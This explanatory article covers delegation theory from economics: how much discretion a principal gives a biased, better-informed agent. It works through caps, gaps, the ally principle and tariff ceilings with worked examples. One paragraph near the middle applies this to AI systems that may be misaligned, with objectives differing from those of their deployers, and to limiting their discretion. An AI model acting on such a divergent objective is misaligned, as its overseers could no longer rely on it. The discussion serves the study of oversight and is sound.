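# Optimal delegation: how much discretion to give an agent whose preferences differ from yours, and what this implies for limits on AI

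## What is the delegation problem?

The delegation problem is deciding how much freedom to give a decision-maker who knows more than the person in charge but wants something slightly different. Economists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly with firms, regulators and governments in mind. They ask which choices to allow and which to forbid when payments cannot resolve the disagreement.

A company might let a branch manager spend up to $60,000 a year on equipment without approval. Head office allows this because it cannot tell from a distance how much equipment the branch needs, which could be anything from none to $100,000 worth. It sets a limit because managers like well-equipped branches, and without a limit this one would always spend $10,000 more than the branch needs.

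Head office is the *principal*, the party that sets the limits and for whom the manager decides. The manager is the *agent*, who knows more and makes the choice. The sum she spends is the *action*. The *state* is what the branch really needs, the fact about the world that determines the best action and that only the agent observes. Her extra $10,000 is the *bias*, the gap between the action the agent prefers and the action the principal would prefer in the same state. The *delegation set* contains the actions that the principal allows, here every sum from zero to $60,000. *Discretion* is how much choice that set leaves the agent, ranging from none if head office permits only one sum to full if it permits any sum. Allowing one unbroken range of actions is called *interval delegation*. The manager's spending limit is the most common kind, a *cap*, which rules out everything above a certain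 point and nothing below it.

### The order of moves

Head office commits to the delegation set before the manager knows what her branch will need that year. Once she learns this, she spends whichever allowed sum she likes best. Head office does not revise the sum afterwards, or reward or punish her for it.

With the $60,000 cap, a manager who finds that the branch needs $30,000 spends $40,000. If it needs $55,000, she would like to spend $65,000 but has to stop at $60,000, so she overspends by only $5,000. If it needs $90,000, she again stops at $60,000, leaving the branch $30,000 short. A good delegation set balances errors like these according to how likely each level of need is. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) describes the general trade-off between flexibility, which lets the principal benefit from the agent's information,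 and restriction, which keeps the agent's bias from affecting the action.

Armstrong and Vickers (2008) set out the general form much as follows in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. The state is θ, the action is a, the principal's payoff is P(a, θ), and the agent's payoff is A(a, θ). For any delegation set D, the agent picks c(θ), the action in D that maximizes A(a, θ). The principal chooses D to maximize the average of P(c(θ), θ) over all states, weighted by their probabilities. The principal can influence c(θ) only by changing the set from which the agent picks it.

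That leaves open what the agent does when two allowed actions are equally attractive. For example, a manager who would like to spend $50,000 may be allowed to spend $40,000 or $60,000 but nothing in between. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of two research traditions on designing rules for people with their own goals, describes two conventions. One is to assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, and the other is to judge a rule by whichever tied choice is worst for the principal. When the possible states are spread smoothly, exact ties almost never occur, so the choice of convention makes little difference in the basic model.

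### What the model assumes

Head office would consider delegating only because the manager knows what the branch needs and it does not. If it could see the need, it would set the sum itself. Limits are useful only if the manager's preferences differ from head office's, since an unbiased manager would pick the right sum every time and a limit could only stop her from doing so. In the basic model, head office knows the manager's bias and how likely each level of need is, but not the actual need.

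This model assumes that the agent learns the state at no cost, which matters more than it seems to. Armstrong and Vickers describe a variant by Szalay (2005) in which the agent fully shares the principal's preferences but must bear a private cost to learn the state. The principal can then gain by forbidding intermediate actions, because an agent who must choose between extremes has more reason to find out which one is right.

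To enforce the limit, head office also has to see what the manager spends, but it doesn't need to see anything else. If the accounts at the end of the year show $58,000 of equipment, head office can confirm that this is under the limit without knowing whether the branch needed it.

Commitment is harder to take for granted. When the manager spends $40,000, head office can work out that the branch needed $30,000, and it wants the difference back. When she stops at $60,000 and asks for more, head office knows that the branch needs at least $50,000 and probably much more, so an exception looks sensible. But a manager who expects clawbacks will spend more to allow for them, and one who expects exceptions will treat the limit as negotiable. The model avoids these problems by assuming that the principal sticks to the set. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect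 Commitment*, point out that real principals rarely have absolute power to delegate authority, and they study what happens when commitment is imperfect.

The remaining assumption is that the principal cannot use *transfers*, payments that depend on the chosen action. A little algebra shows how much work it does. Suppose the manager's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between what she spends and what she would like to spend, (a − θ − b)², where b is her bias, and suppose she weighs money on the same scale. Now charge her 2b for each unit of spending. She minimises (a − θ − b)² + 2ba, and the minimum is at a = θ. She spends exactly what the branch needs, in every state, with no limit at all. (She would want a higher salary in return for putting up with the charge.)

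A principal may limit an agent's choices instead of paying her to choose well for several reasons. Sometimes the law forbids the payments, as Amador and Bagwell note of regulators and the firms they regulate, and sometimes social or ethical objections discourage them. Armstrong and Vickers add that an agent inside a firm usually has several tasks, and paying her for one that is easy to measure may lead her to neglect the others. Even a principal who can pay may not want to pay enough to align the agent's preferences fully with her own. In Krishna and Morgan's model of imperfect commitment, the principal could buy full alignment and then hand over authority, but doing so was never the best contract.

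The assumption that payments are impossible does not have to hold exactly. Amador and Bagwell extend their model of trade agreements to payments that lose part of their value in transfer. If the losses are large enough, the best agreement is the same as with no payments, but if they are small enough, governments can improve on a simple limit.

### How this differs from paying for effort

The phrase "principal-agent problem" more often refers to a model in which the principal cannot observe the agent's effort and uses pay to encourage it. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a machine repairman. The owner sees how long the machine runs before it breaks down but not how hard the repairman worked, and luck also affects the running time. The owner therefore pays by running time, which makes a risk-averse repairman bear some of the luck, and the best contract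 accepts less effort in order to reduce his risk. In Holmström's numerical version, the repairman puts in half the effort he would under the best contract with observable effort. If the owner could observe effort, a contract that penalised the wrong amount would be enough. Such a contract is not enough in the delegation problem, because the principal observes the action but does not know which action was right.

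In practice, the two problems overlap. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) observes that firms use performance pay sparingly and keep most employees on fixed pay, and he argues that many bureaucratic rules exist to do what pay does badly. His example is an employee who works from home, where sport, television and other projects compete with the employer's task. The lower the commission on that task, the more of these private activities the employer should forbid. Delegation theory studies the extreme case, in which pay has no influence on the decision and the principal can only restrict the agent's choices.

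### Holmström's thesis

Delegation theory goes back to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, submitted to Stanford University in December 1977. His 1979 paper on hidden effort drew partly on the thesis's fourth chapter, but it built on a model that James Mirrlees had introduced a few years before. Amador and Bagwell credit the thesis with the first definition and analysis of the delegation problem. Holmström gave conditions under which a best delegation set exists and worked out the best set in a series of examples. He mostly compared single unbroken ranges with one another, because organisations commonly use them, though for one example he also showed that a single range was the best of all possible sets.

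His paper *On The Theory of Delegation* followed in 1984 and is the version most later authors cite. The claim that an agent should get more discretion when its preferences are closer to the principal's is now called the *ally principle*, and Armstrong and Vickers trace it to this paper. Holmström derived it for delegation sets that are single ranges, and it can fail for other sets.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström traces his interest in incentives to an earlier job. Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, hired him to implement a company-wide planning model, and he toured the factories to arrange the data collection. The staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He came to distrust the data, partly for technical reasons and partly because he suspected that staff were gaming the numbers, and he advised the company to drop the project.

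### Why a set of actions is as good as a formula

A head office that distrusts its managers' numbers can do at least as well with a well-chosen delegation set as it can by asking for a report and applying a formula to it, provided it announces the formula in advance and uses no randomness.

Suppose head office knows that the manager wants $10,000 more than her branch needs, so it promises to approve $10,000 less than the need she reports, and accepts reports of up to $100,000. If the branch needs $30,000, she wants $40,000 and reports $50,000 to get it. If the branch needs $85,000, she wants $95,000, but the most she can get is $90,000, by reporting $100,000. The formula therefore has the same effect as letting her choose any budget up to $90,000.

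The same is true of any rule that turns each report into one definite action. Head office cannot check the report against the truth, so the manager can get any action that the rule assigns to some report, and she will make the report that produces her favourite. She would choose the same action in every state if head office gave her all of those actions as a delegation set.

One can also turn a set of actions into a formula that prescribes, for each state the agent might report, the action in the set that she would like best in that state. The agent then has no reason to lie, because a lie can only get her a different action from the same set, and she likes none of them better than the one she gets by telling the truth. Armstrong and Vickers give the argument in brief. Designing a contract therefore reduces to choosing a set of decisions, as Alonso and Matouschek (2008) put it in *Optimal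 delegation*.

The argument holds only if the principal has no evidence of its own about the state. If auditors could catch false reports, head office could punish lying, and a formula might then achieve outcomes that no delegation set can.

The equivalence also requires the rule to be deterministic, so that each report leads to one definite action. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) studies the wider class in which each report leads to a lottery over actions. An agent who dislikes uncertainty will avoid reports that lead to a gamble, so the principal can use lotteries as a deterrent, which a plain set of actions does not allow. A version of the equivalence still holds, because the principal could offer a menu of lotteries instead of asking for reports. Armstrong and Vickers cite work by Kovác and Mylovanov which found, broadly, that lotteries add nothing when a single range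 is already the best deterministic set, and that they sometimes help when it is not.

### Where economists have used the model

Price regulation fits the model closely. A monopolist knows its own costs but the regulator does not, and the monopolist wants to charge more than the regulator thinks right. Baron and Myerson analysed the problem in 1982, assuming that the regulator and the firm could pay each other. Alonso and Matouschek objected that such payments are often forbidden, which leaves the regulator to decide which prices to permit. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) adds a possibility they had left out, that a firm may refuse to produce at all if the permitted prices do not suit it.

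Amador and Bagwell apply the model to tariff ceilings. Two governments negotiate a trade agreement before either knows how hard its own industries will lobby for protection. Later the importing government feels that pressure, which outsiders can't measure, and chooses a tariff from those the agreement allows. The principal here represents the two governments' joint welfare when they sign, rather than a person or an office, and the agent is whichever government later sets the tariff. In practice, members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs rather than exact ones.

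A legislature that empowers an agency to set pollution standards is in a similar position. The agency's staff understand the chemistry and engineering better than the legislators do, but they may care more or less about pollution, and the statute limits what they may decide. Alonso and Matouschek apply their results to the design of legislative rules. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, list politics, regulation and firms among the cases where an uninformed decision-maker commonly has to do without payments. The principal and the agent can also be the same person at different times. Armstrong and Vickers mention someone who expects her tastes to change and so restricts her future choices.

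The delegation problem arises with AI because people hand decisions to systems that may know more than they do and may be *misaligned*, meaning that the system's effective objective differs from that of the people who deploy it. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a designer who does not know the relevant facts and cannot tell whether the AI that does know them aims to help or harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can still be rational if its greater accuracy or wider reach brings large enough gains.

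## Why does a limit beat full discretion?

A well-placed cap lowers any choice the agent would have made above it, which on average brings those choices closer to what the principal wants. When the agent would choose something below the cap, the principal still benefits from the agent's knowledge.

Economists usually show this with an example simple enough to solve by hand. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) uses it as a benchmark. The state θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal wants the action a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)², so the loss from an error of 0.2 is four times the loss from an error of 0.1. The agent wants θ + b, and from any delegation set she picks the action closest to θ + b. For the branch manager who always wants $10,000 more than her branch needs, b is 0.1 if one unit is $100,000.

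### Solving the example

If the principal does not delegate, it has to fix the action in advance. Its best choice is 1/2, the average state. Its expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

With full discretion, the agent chooses θ + b. The action is too high by b in every state, so the loss is b². Full discretion is better than a fixed action when b is below about 0.289.

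Now suppose the principal sets a cap, c. The agent chooses θ + b until that reaches c, which happens when θ = c − b, and in all higher states she chooses c. The expected loss is

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The term (c − b)b² is the loss from states where the agent gets what she wants, and the rest is the loss from states where the cap stops her. The derivative of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. At that cap, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

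The best cap binds in states above 1 − 2b, which make up a share 2b of all states. The capped action, 1 − b, is the midpoint of these states, so the average squared error there is b²/3 instead of b². The cap therefore reduces the principal's average squared error by (2/3)b² in a share 2b of states, which gives the total saving of (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Loss with fixed action | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap | States in which the cap binds |
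|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 100% |

When b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. In state 0.7, the agent would like 0.9 but has to settle for 0.8, which halves her error. In state 0.8, the cap makes her choose exactly what the principal wants. In state 1, she would like 1.2 but gets 0.8, which is too low by 0.2, but 1.2 would have been too high by the same amount. So this cap never leaves the principal worse off than full discretion would.

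With b = 0.4, full discretion gives the principal almost twice the loss of a fixed action, so a principal choosing between those two options would keep the decision for itself. It does better by turning its fixed action of 0.5 into a cap and letting the agent go lower. The agent does so only when even she thinks 0.5 is too high, and because her bias is upward, the principal would then want to go lower still. For the same reason, a lower limit would not help the principal in this example. The cap reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.079, and raising the cap to 0.6 reduces it further, to 0.075.

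At b = 0.5 the best cap is 0.5. The agent wants at least that much in every state, so she always chooses it, and delegating is no better than fixing the action. The same is true for any larger bias.

### Where to put the cap

The principal should raise the cap from 0.5 to 0.6, even though its own best guess is 0.5, because the cap affects the action only when the agent wants to go at least that high. An agent with a bias of 0.4 reaches a cap of 0.5 only when the state is at least 0.1. The average of those states is 0.55, so the principal should allow a little more than 0.5.

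At the best cap, no such correction remains, because the cap equals the principal's best guess of the state given that the agent wants to go at least that high. In the example, the agent reaches the cap in states from c − b to 1, whose average is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b again. Ball and Gao (2023) state the same condition for a wider class of preferences and distributions in *Benefiting from Bias*.

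A looser or tighter cap misses this balance. With b = 0.2 and a cap of 0.9, the agent reaches the cap in states above 0.7. Their average is 0.85, so 0.9 is too high for them, and the loss rises from 0.0293 to 0.0310. With a cap of 0.7 she reaches it in states above 0.5, whose average is 0.75, so the cap is too low and the loss is 0.0317. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, derives a general formula for the effect of moving the cap. With the state measured as the principal's ideal action, it reads

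dL/dc = 2 × Pr(θ > c − b) × (c − E[θ | θ > c − b]).

The bracket is the cap minus the average of the states in which the cap binds. If this difference is negative, raising the cap helps, and if it is positive, lowering the cap helps.

The principal does not have to set the cap exactly right. For b up to 1/3, the formula for L(c) implies that every cap between 1 − 2b and 1 + b beats full discretion. Even a cap of 1, which forbids only actions that are too high for the principal in every state, achieves half the saving of the best cap.

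A limit can still be much too tight. If the branch's needs were equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, the best limit would be $90,000, and any limit below $80,000 would be worse than none. With the $60,000 limit, head office's loss would be more than two and a half times its loss under full discretion. That limit would be the best one only if large needs were rare enough that the branch needed $60,000 on average in years when it needed at least $50,000.

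The saving therefore depends on how often high states occur. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal who knows the range of possible states but not how likely each one is, and who judges a rule by its largest expected loss in any single state. For b up to 1/2, they find that no fixed delegation set reduces that loss below b², the loss under full discretion. The cap in the example lowers the average loss, but it does not restrain the agent in a state such as 0.3.

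Tariff ceilings are an example of a cap that can leave a lot of discretion. In Amador and Bagwell's model, a government sets its tariff below the agreed ceiling unless its industries put it under heavy pressure. World Trade Organization members often charge less than their ceilings allow. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Bouet and Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the ceilings.

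### Smaller bias, more discretion

The ally principle follows from the solution. The best cap, 1 − b, falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 of extra bias, and the share of states in which the agent can take her preferred action, 1 − 2b, falls by 0.2.

A more biased agent should get a lower cap because its wish for a high action is weaker evidence that a high action is right. An agent with a bias of 0.2 wants to exceed a cap of 0.8 only in states above 0.6. Those states average 0.8, so the cap is right on average. An agent with a bias of 0.3 wants to exceed the same cap in all states above 0.5, which average 0.75, so the principal should lower the cap.

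This result does not depend on the uniform distribution. Ball and Gao allow the bias to differ from state to state and find, under their conditions, that the best cap for an agent who knows the state falls if the bias increases in every state. Jia considers a principal who knows only the average state and wants the best guarantee across all distributions with that average. The best rule is then to draw the cap at random, and a larger bias shifts the whole range of possible caps downwards. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies a rather different model, in which an agent selects one of two projects, and finds that the principal gives the agent more authority as the two parties' payoffs become more closely correlated. All of these models assume that the principal knows how biased the agent is, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

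### More uncertainty, more discretion

An agent should also get more discretion when the principal is less certain about the state. In the example, if the range of states widens equally in both directions from 1 to W, its midpoint stays at 1/2 and the principal's expected loss from fixing the action becomes W²/12. The best cap is still b below the highest possible state, and by Anesi and Seidmann's calculation its expected loss is b² − 4b³/(3W).

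Suppose b is 0.4 and the width of the range of states doubles from 1 to 2. The expected loss from a fixed action rises from 0.083 to 0.333, but the expected loss under the best cap rises only from 0.075 to 0.117. The gain from delegating therefore grows about 25-fold, from 0.009 to 0.216. The share of states in which the agent can choose her preferred action also rises, from 20% to 60%. Delegation gains more when states are widely spread because a fixed action can then be far from the best one, while the error under the best cap never exceeds b.

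How much freedom the agent gets depends only on the ratio of her bias, b, to the width of the range, W. Delegating is worthwhile whenever that ratio is below one half, so a bias that rules out delegation in a predictable setting may be tolerable in an unpredictable one.

Anesi and Seidmann note that Holmström derived the link between risk and discretion for losses that grow with the square of the error, and that it can fail for other losses. The link also depends on which states become more uncertain. The best limit depends only on the states in which the agent reaches it, so if head office becomes less sure about small needs alone, it has no reason to change the spending limit.

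Even if uncertainty makes the agent's knowledge more valuable, the principal can do better with a less informed agent. Anesi and Seidmann show that this can happen even in the uniform example. Let b be 0.2, and suppose that the agent cannot tell the states between 0.5 and 0.6 apart, so she treats them all as 0.55 and prefers the action 0.75. If the principal forbids everything between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent is indifferent between those two actions, and she chooses 0.7 if she breaks the tie in the principal's favour. Under the ordinary cap, a fully informed agent would choose actions ranging from 0.7 to 0.8 in these states, which is worse for the principal. Forbidding the same actions would not have this effect on a fully informed agent, because she would choose 0.8 whenever the state was above 0.55.

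### Where the ally principle fails

Anesi and Seidmann distinguish the claim about discretion from another claim with the same name, which is that the principal prefers to appoint a less biased agent. Both claims hold in the uniform example, but either can fail while the other holds.

The claim about discretion can fail when there are only a few possible states. A revised version of Anesi and Seidmann (2011) illustrates such a problem with juries. Jurors may be too keen to reach a verdict, and so convict on a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious one is unclear. Judges therefore tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree the defendant committed that offence. A jury that suspects murder, but is sure the defendant did not commit manslaughter, must not convict on manslaughter as a compromise.

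Forbidding compromises is useful whenever the states are far apart. Suppose there are three equally likely states, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the principal allows only those three actions. In state 0, an agent with a bias of 0.2 would prefer 0.2, but the closest allowed action is 0, so she chooses that. She also makes the right choice in the other two states, so the principal loses nothing.

An agent with a bias of 0.4 would choose 0.5 in state 0. The principal can prevent this by raising the lowest action, which makes it more attractive to her, and raising the middle action, which makes it less attractive. In Anesi and Seidmann's solution, the best set of actions is 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1. In state 0 the agent would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.1 and 0.7, and the model assumes she breaks the tie by choosing the lower action.

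The more biased agent therefore has as many options as the less biased one, spread over the same distance, but all of hers are higher. Neither set contains the other, so it is hard to say that she has less discretion. Her choices even vary slightly more, with a variance of 0.169 compared with 0.167. Anesi and Seidmann prove that, in their model, a small increase in bias usually moves the whole set up without shrinking it, once the bias is large enough to make the principal worse off and as long as delegating is still worthwhile.

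A large enough increase in bias does reduce the agent's options. If the bias rises to 0.6, the best set has only two actions, 0.3 and 0.9. As the number of equally spaced states grows, the best set approaches the one in the uniform example, so the counterexample matters for a decision with a few distinct cases, such as a verdict, and much less for a budget. The claim about appointments still holds, because a less biased agent offered the same set is less tempted by the higher options, and the principal always does better with her.

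The claim about appointments can fail when learning the state takes the agent effort. Ball and Gao find that the principal may then prefer an agent with a small bias to one with none. As in Szalay's variant, the principal can encourage effort by forbidding some actions, in this case the action the agent would choose if she learned nothing. If the agent is unbiased, the principal would also want that action when nobody knows the state, so the ban hurts the principal whenever the agent's investigation fails. If the agent is slightly biased, she and the principal favour different actions when nobody knows the state, so the principal can forbid her favourite and still allow its own.

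The benefit of bias is small. In the uniform example, with the cost function Ball and Gao use for illustration, the best bias is never more than about 0.045. When the cost of information is near the level where bias helps most, choosing the ideally biased agent over an unbiased one gains the principal as much as removing a bias of 0.027 from an agent who already knows the state. By the formula for the best cap, that gain is about 0.0007, or less than 1% of the loss from fixing the action. It is a reason not to worry about very small biases, but it hardly justifies looking for them. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) also finds that, when information is costly, a principal can gain from an agent whose beliefs or preferences differ from its own.

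Alonso and Matouschek show that when the bias varies with the state, the principal may give a better-aligned agent less discretion, because fewer options can make the agent's choices respond more strongly to the state. An agent's bias can also help the principal keep to its own plans or deal with others. Ball and Gao mention Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument that a central banker who cares especially strongly about stabilising inflation can help with time inconsistency, where a government is later tempted to abandon the policy it announced. The basic delegation model leaves out this use of bias because the principal in that model can already commit.

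## What shape should the limit take?

Head office could set a minimum as well as a cap, allow only a few fixed sums, or forbid a middle range and allow everything on either side. In the uniform example, none of these beats the best cap. Much of delegation theory is about how far that result extends. Kleiner (2022) notes in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* that economists have used results of this kind to explain limits on managers' spending, ceilings on regulated prices and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

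### What a gap does

Suppose the manager may spend any amount up to $90,000 except sums between $40,000 and $50,000. If she would like to spend $42,000, she spends $40,000 instead, which is closer to what the branch needs. If she would like to spend $48,000, she spends $50,000 and overspends by even more. When all levels of need are equally likely, the gap leaves her average spending unchanged but makes it follow the branch's needs less closely. In the uniform example, a gap of width w raises the average squared error in the affected states from b² to b² + w²/12, so any such gap hurts the principal.

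A gap helps only if it lowers the agent's action more often than it raises it, or if it lowers the action where the bias is large and raises it where the bias is small. Amador and Bagwell use this reasoning to explain their own conditions. For a principal who minds squared errors, the calculation fits in one formula. Let y be the action the agent would most like to take, f(y) the probability density of y, and B(y) the bias when she wants y. Forbidding a narrow band of width w around y changes the principal's expected loss by approximately

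(w³/12) × [f(y) + d/dy (B(y) f(y))].

The first term in the bracket, f(y), is the loss from less precise actions. The other term is negative when the bias or the density falls as y rises. If either falls steeply enough to make the whole bracket negative at an action the agent could otherwise choose freely, the principal gains by forbidding the actions around it.

### When a single range is best

Melumad and Shibano kept the uniform distribution and squared errors but let the bias change linearly with the state. If the principal's ideal action rises by s whenever the agent's rises by 1, the bracket equals 2 − s. A single range is therefore best as long as s is at most 2, meaning that the principal wants to respond to the state no more than twice as strongly as the agent does. With a constant bias, s is 1, which is well within this limit.

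Martimort and Semenov (2006) instead kept the bias constant, allowed other distributions, and found a condition on the distribution that is sufficient for a single range to be optimal. Ball and Gao use a condition of this kind, which for a constant bias is f′/f > −1/b. The density can rise at any rate but cannot fall too fast. For the branch manager, this means that a need of $50,000 must be at least 37% as likely as a need of $40,000, and the same applies to any two needs $10,000 apart. If the likelihood instead fell to a quarter with each extra $10,000 of need, most of the managers affected by a gap would be near its lower end. The gap would then lower their spending more often than it raised it, and head office would gain.

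Alonso and Matouschek let both the bias and the distribution vary. Their condition uses the backward bias, which for any action y is the probability that the agent wants at most y, multiplied by the difference between y and the average action the principal wants in those states. As *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the result, the best set has no gaps if the backward bias is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps increasing. The bracket in the formula above is the second derivative of the backward bias, so the condition means that no small gap would help anywhere.

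Alonso and Matouschek also showed that their conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's, because the bracket in the formula approaches f(y), which is positive, as the bias shrinks towards zero in every state. The bias must also change slowly, because even a tiny bias may call for a gap at a point where it drops abruptly.

They also worked out when delegation has any value at all. In their setting, the principal can test this by checking whether it would gain from allowing one more action besides its best fixed one. Suppose head office would fix the budget at $50,000 but is considering allowing $60,000 as well. The manager would take the larger sum whenever she wanted more than $55,000, so head office gains if the branch's average need in those years is above $55,000. With a bias of $10,000 and all needs equally likely, that average is $72,500,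 well above $55,000, so head office gains from allowing the larger budget.

In general, delegation has value if there is some action m above the best fixed action such that the principal wants more than m, on average, when the agent wants at least m. It also has value if there is some m below the best fixed action such that the principal wants less than m, on average, when the agent wants at most m. If adding a single action never helps, no larger set does either, because the gain from a larger set is the sum of gains from steps like these. In the uniform example, the test fails once b reaches 1/2.

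Amador and Bagwell considered payoffs more general than squared errors. Their condition depends on κ, the lowest ratio, over all states and actions, of the curvature of the principal's payoff to that of the agent's. The extra variation that a gap causes hurts the principal more when the principal's payoff curves more sharply. In their version of the bracket, κ multiplies the density, and the principal's marginal loss at the agent's favourite action replaces the bias. They also add conditions at the ends of the range. A cap must be right on average when it binds, and the principal must not gain by also allowing some higher action. For a family of preferences that includes squared errors, a single range is best only if all these conditions hold.

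The conditions are much simpler when the agent always wants too high an action and the difference between the two payoffs depends on the action but not on the state. A cap is then best if higher states are at least as likely as lower ones, κ is at least 1/2, and the best cap binds in some states but not all. If κ is low, a gap may help for two reasons. The principal minds the extra variation less, and the agent's bias may shrink as the action rises, so pushing some actions up hurts the principal less than pushing others down helps.

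### Tariff ceilings

Trade agreements fit this simpler case. In Amador and Bagwell's model, a government that raises a tariff increases its own producers' profits but reduces welfare abroad. It gives those profits a weight of γ and gives its consumers' interests and tariff revenue a weight of 1. A high γ means heavy political pressure from its industries. The government ignores the harm abroad, so it usually wants a higher tariff than is best for the two countries together. That harm depends on the tariff but not on γ.

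In Amador and Bagwell's example with linear supply and demand, κ is 2/3, so a ceiling is the best agreement if heavy pressure is at least as likely as light pressure. Suppose γ is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1.6. Without an agreement, the government would choose a tariff between 0.050 and 0.141, depending on the pressure. The best tariff for the two countries together would be between 0 and 0.129, and a tariff of 0.167 would stop trade. By their formula, the best ceiling is 0.094. It binds only when γ is above 1.3, so the government stays below it half the time.

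The ceiling has to suit the years of heavy pressure, so in a quiet year the government wants a tariff below it. Even that tariff is too high for the two countries together, and an agreement that fixed the tariff at 0.094 would raise it further. Trade negotiators call the difference between the ceiling and the actual tariff "binding overhang". In this model the best possible agreement produces overhang, so overhang is not necessarily a sign that an agreement is too weak.

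If γ could instead be as high as 1.7, the ceiling would rise to 0.141 and bind only one year in seven. The disagreement disappears as pressure approaches a γ of 1.75, because at that level the government's preferred tariff and the best joint tariff would both stop trade. Amador and Bagwell also cite work by Beshkar, Bond and Rho, who found that smaller countries should have higher ceilings and will more often stay below them.

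Bagwell and Staiger (2005) considered an escape clause, which adds a second, higher tariff ceiling for exceptional times. To discourage governments from using it in ordinary years, the agreement could forbid all tariffs between the two ceilings or require a burdensome procedure. Under Amador and Bagwell's conditions, neither version improves on a single ceiling. But in a model with only two possible levels of political pressure, Bagwell (2009) found that a single ceiling was not the best agreement.

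A ceiling can also be best when firms sell differentiated products, provided consumers are fairly willing to switch between varieties. This version of the model requires an elasticity of substitution of at least 3, and Amador and Bagwell cite estimates from about 4 to 9. For monopolies, *Persuasion Meets Delegation* finds that a price cap is the best regulation when demand is linear and the firm's possible costs cluster around one most likely value. The cap should be higher if the firm can shut down instead of producing at a loss.

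### An agent that responds too little

Suppose head office wants a factory to make large changes to its output as demand changes, but the factory's manager prefers small ones. Depending on demand, the manager's preferred change is equally likely to be anything from a cut of 10 units to an increase of 10. Head office always wants three times the manager's preferred change, so its own range runs from a cut of 30 to an increase of 30. The manager has no overall bias towards high or low output, so a cap would not help.

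The best set allows only two choices, a cut of 15 and a rise of 15. The manager finds both too drastic but still chooses the one in the right direction. Each choice equals the average change head office wants in the years the manager picks it. Head office's expected squared error is 75, compared with 133 under full discretion and 300 if it allows no change. This is Melumad and Shibano's model with s equal to 3. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives the exact solution for every case in which the best set consists of two such extreme actions.

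The agent may also respond too little over only part of the range. An official might prefer to fund each project in proportion to its promise, while a mayor wants to fund good projects almost fully and give weak ones almost nothing. Amador and colleagues solve an example like this, in which the official's ideal share of funding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one version, the mayor wants to give nothing when that share is below 3/8 and full funding when it is above 5/8, with a steep rise in between. The best rule lets the official choose any share up to 0.07 or from 0.93 upwards, but nothing in between. It reduces the mayor's expected loss from 0.047 under full discretion to 0.017.

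Menus with gaps are also common outside economic models. Amador and colleagues mention hospitals that ask volunteers to choose from fixed shifts and charities that suggest a few donation amounts. Convenience may explain many of these menus, and we can't tell from a menu alone why someone chose to offer it. Amador and colleagues find that a gap can also be useful when the principal does not know how likely each state is.

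### An agent that must work to learn the state

In Szalay's variant, forbidding intermediate actions gives an agent who shares the principal's preferences more reason to learn the state. To see how much this helps, suppose that in the uniform example with no bias, learning the state with probability e costs the agent 0.05 × [(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e], which has the form of Szalay's main example. Under full discretion, she chooses 0.5 if she learns nothing, with an expected loss of 0.083, and loses nothing if she learns the state. Learning is therefore worth 0.083 to her, and she puts in enough effort to learn the state 81% of the time.

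Now suppose the principal forbids everything between 0.38 and 0.62, which is close to the best gap for this cost. An agent who learns nothing must choose one end of the gap, and her expected loss rises to 0.098. If she learns the state, her expected loss is only 0.001, because most states lie outside the gap and the rest are close to its edges. Her success rate rises to 86%. The principal's expected loss falls by about 4%, from 0.0157 to 0.0151, which is a small gain for a rule that forbids almost a quarter of the useful actions.

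Ball and Gao give the agent an upward bias as well. In the uniform example, if the bias is no more than 1/4, the best set of permitted actions has both a gap and a cap, however hard the information is to acquire. The gap surrounds the action the agent would choose if she learned nothing. The cap is higher than it would be for an agent who already knew the state, because the chance to take high actions gives the uninformed agent another reason to learn.

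When the bias is larger than 1/4, the usual cap is already below the action the agent would choose without information. Allowing actions above that choice would encourage effort, but it would also let her act on a large bias. A single range is then best if information is easy enough to acquire. For some levels of bias, a gap is worthwhile only if information is moderately hard to acquire, because the agent learns a lot anyway when it is easy and learns little even with a gap when it is hard. Ball and Gao also found cases where the best set is a single range plus one isolated action that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent takes that action only if she learns that the state is very high, but having the option still makes learning more attractive.

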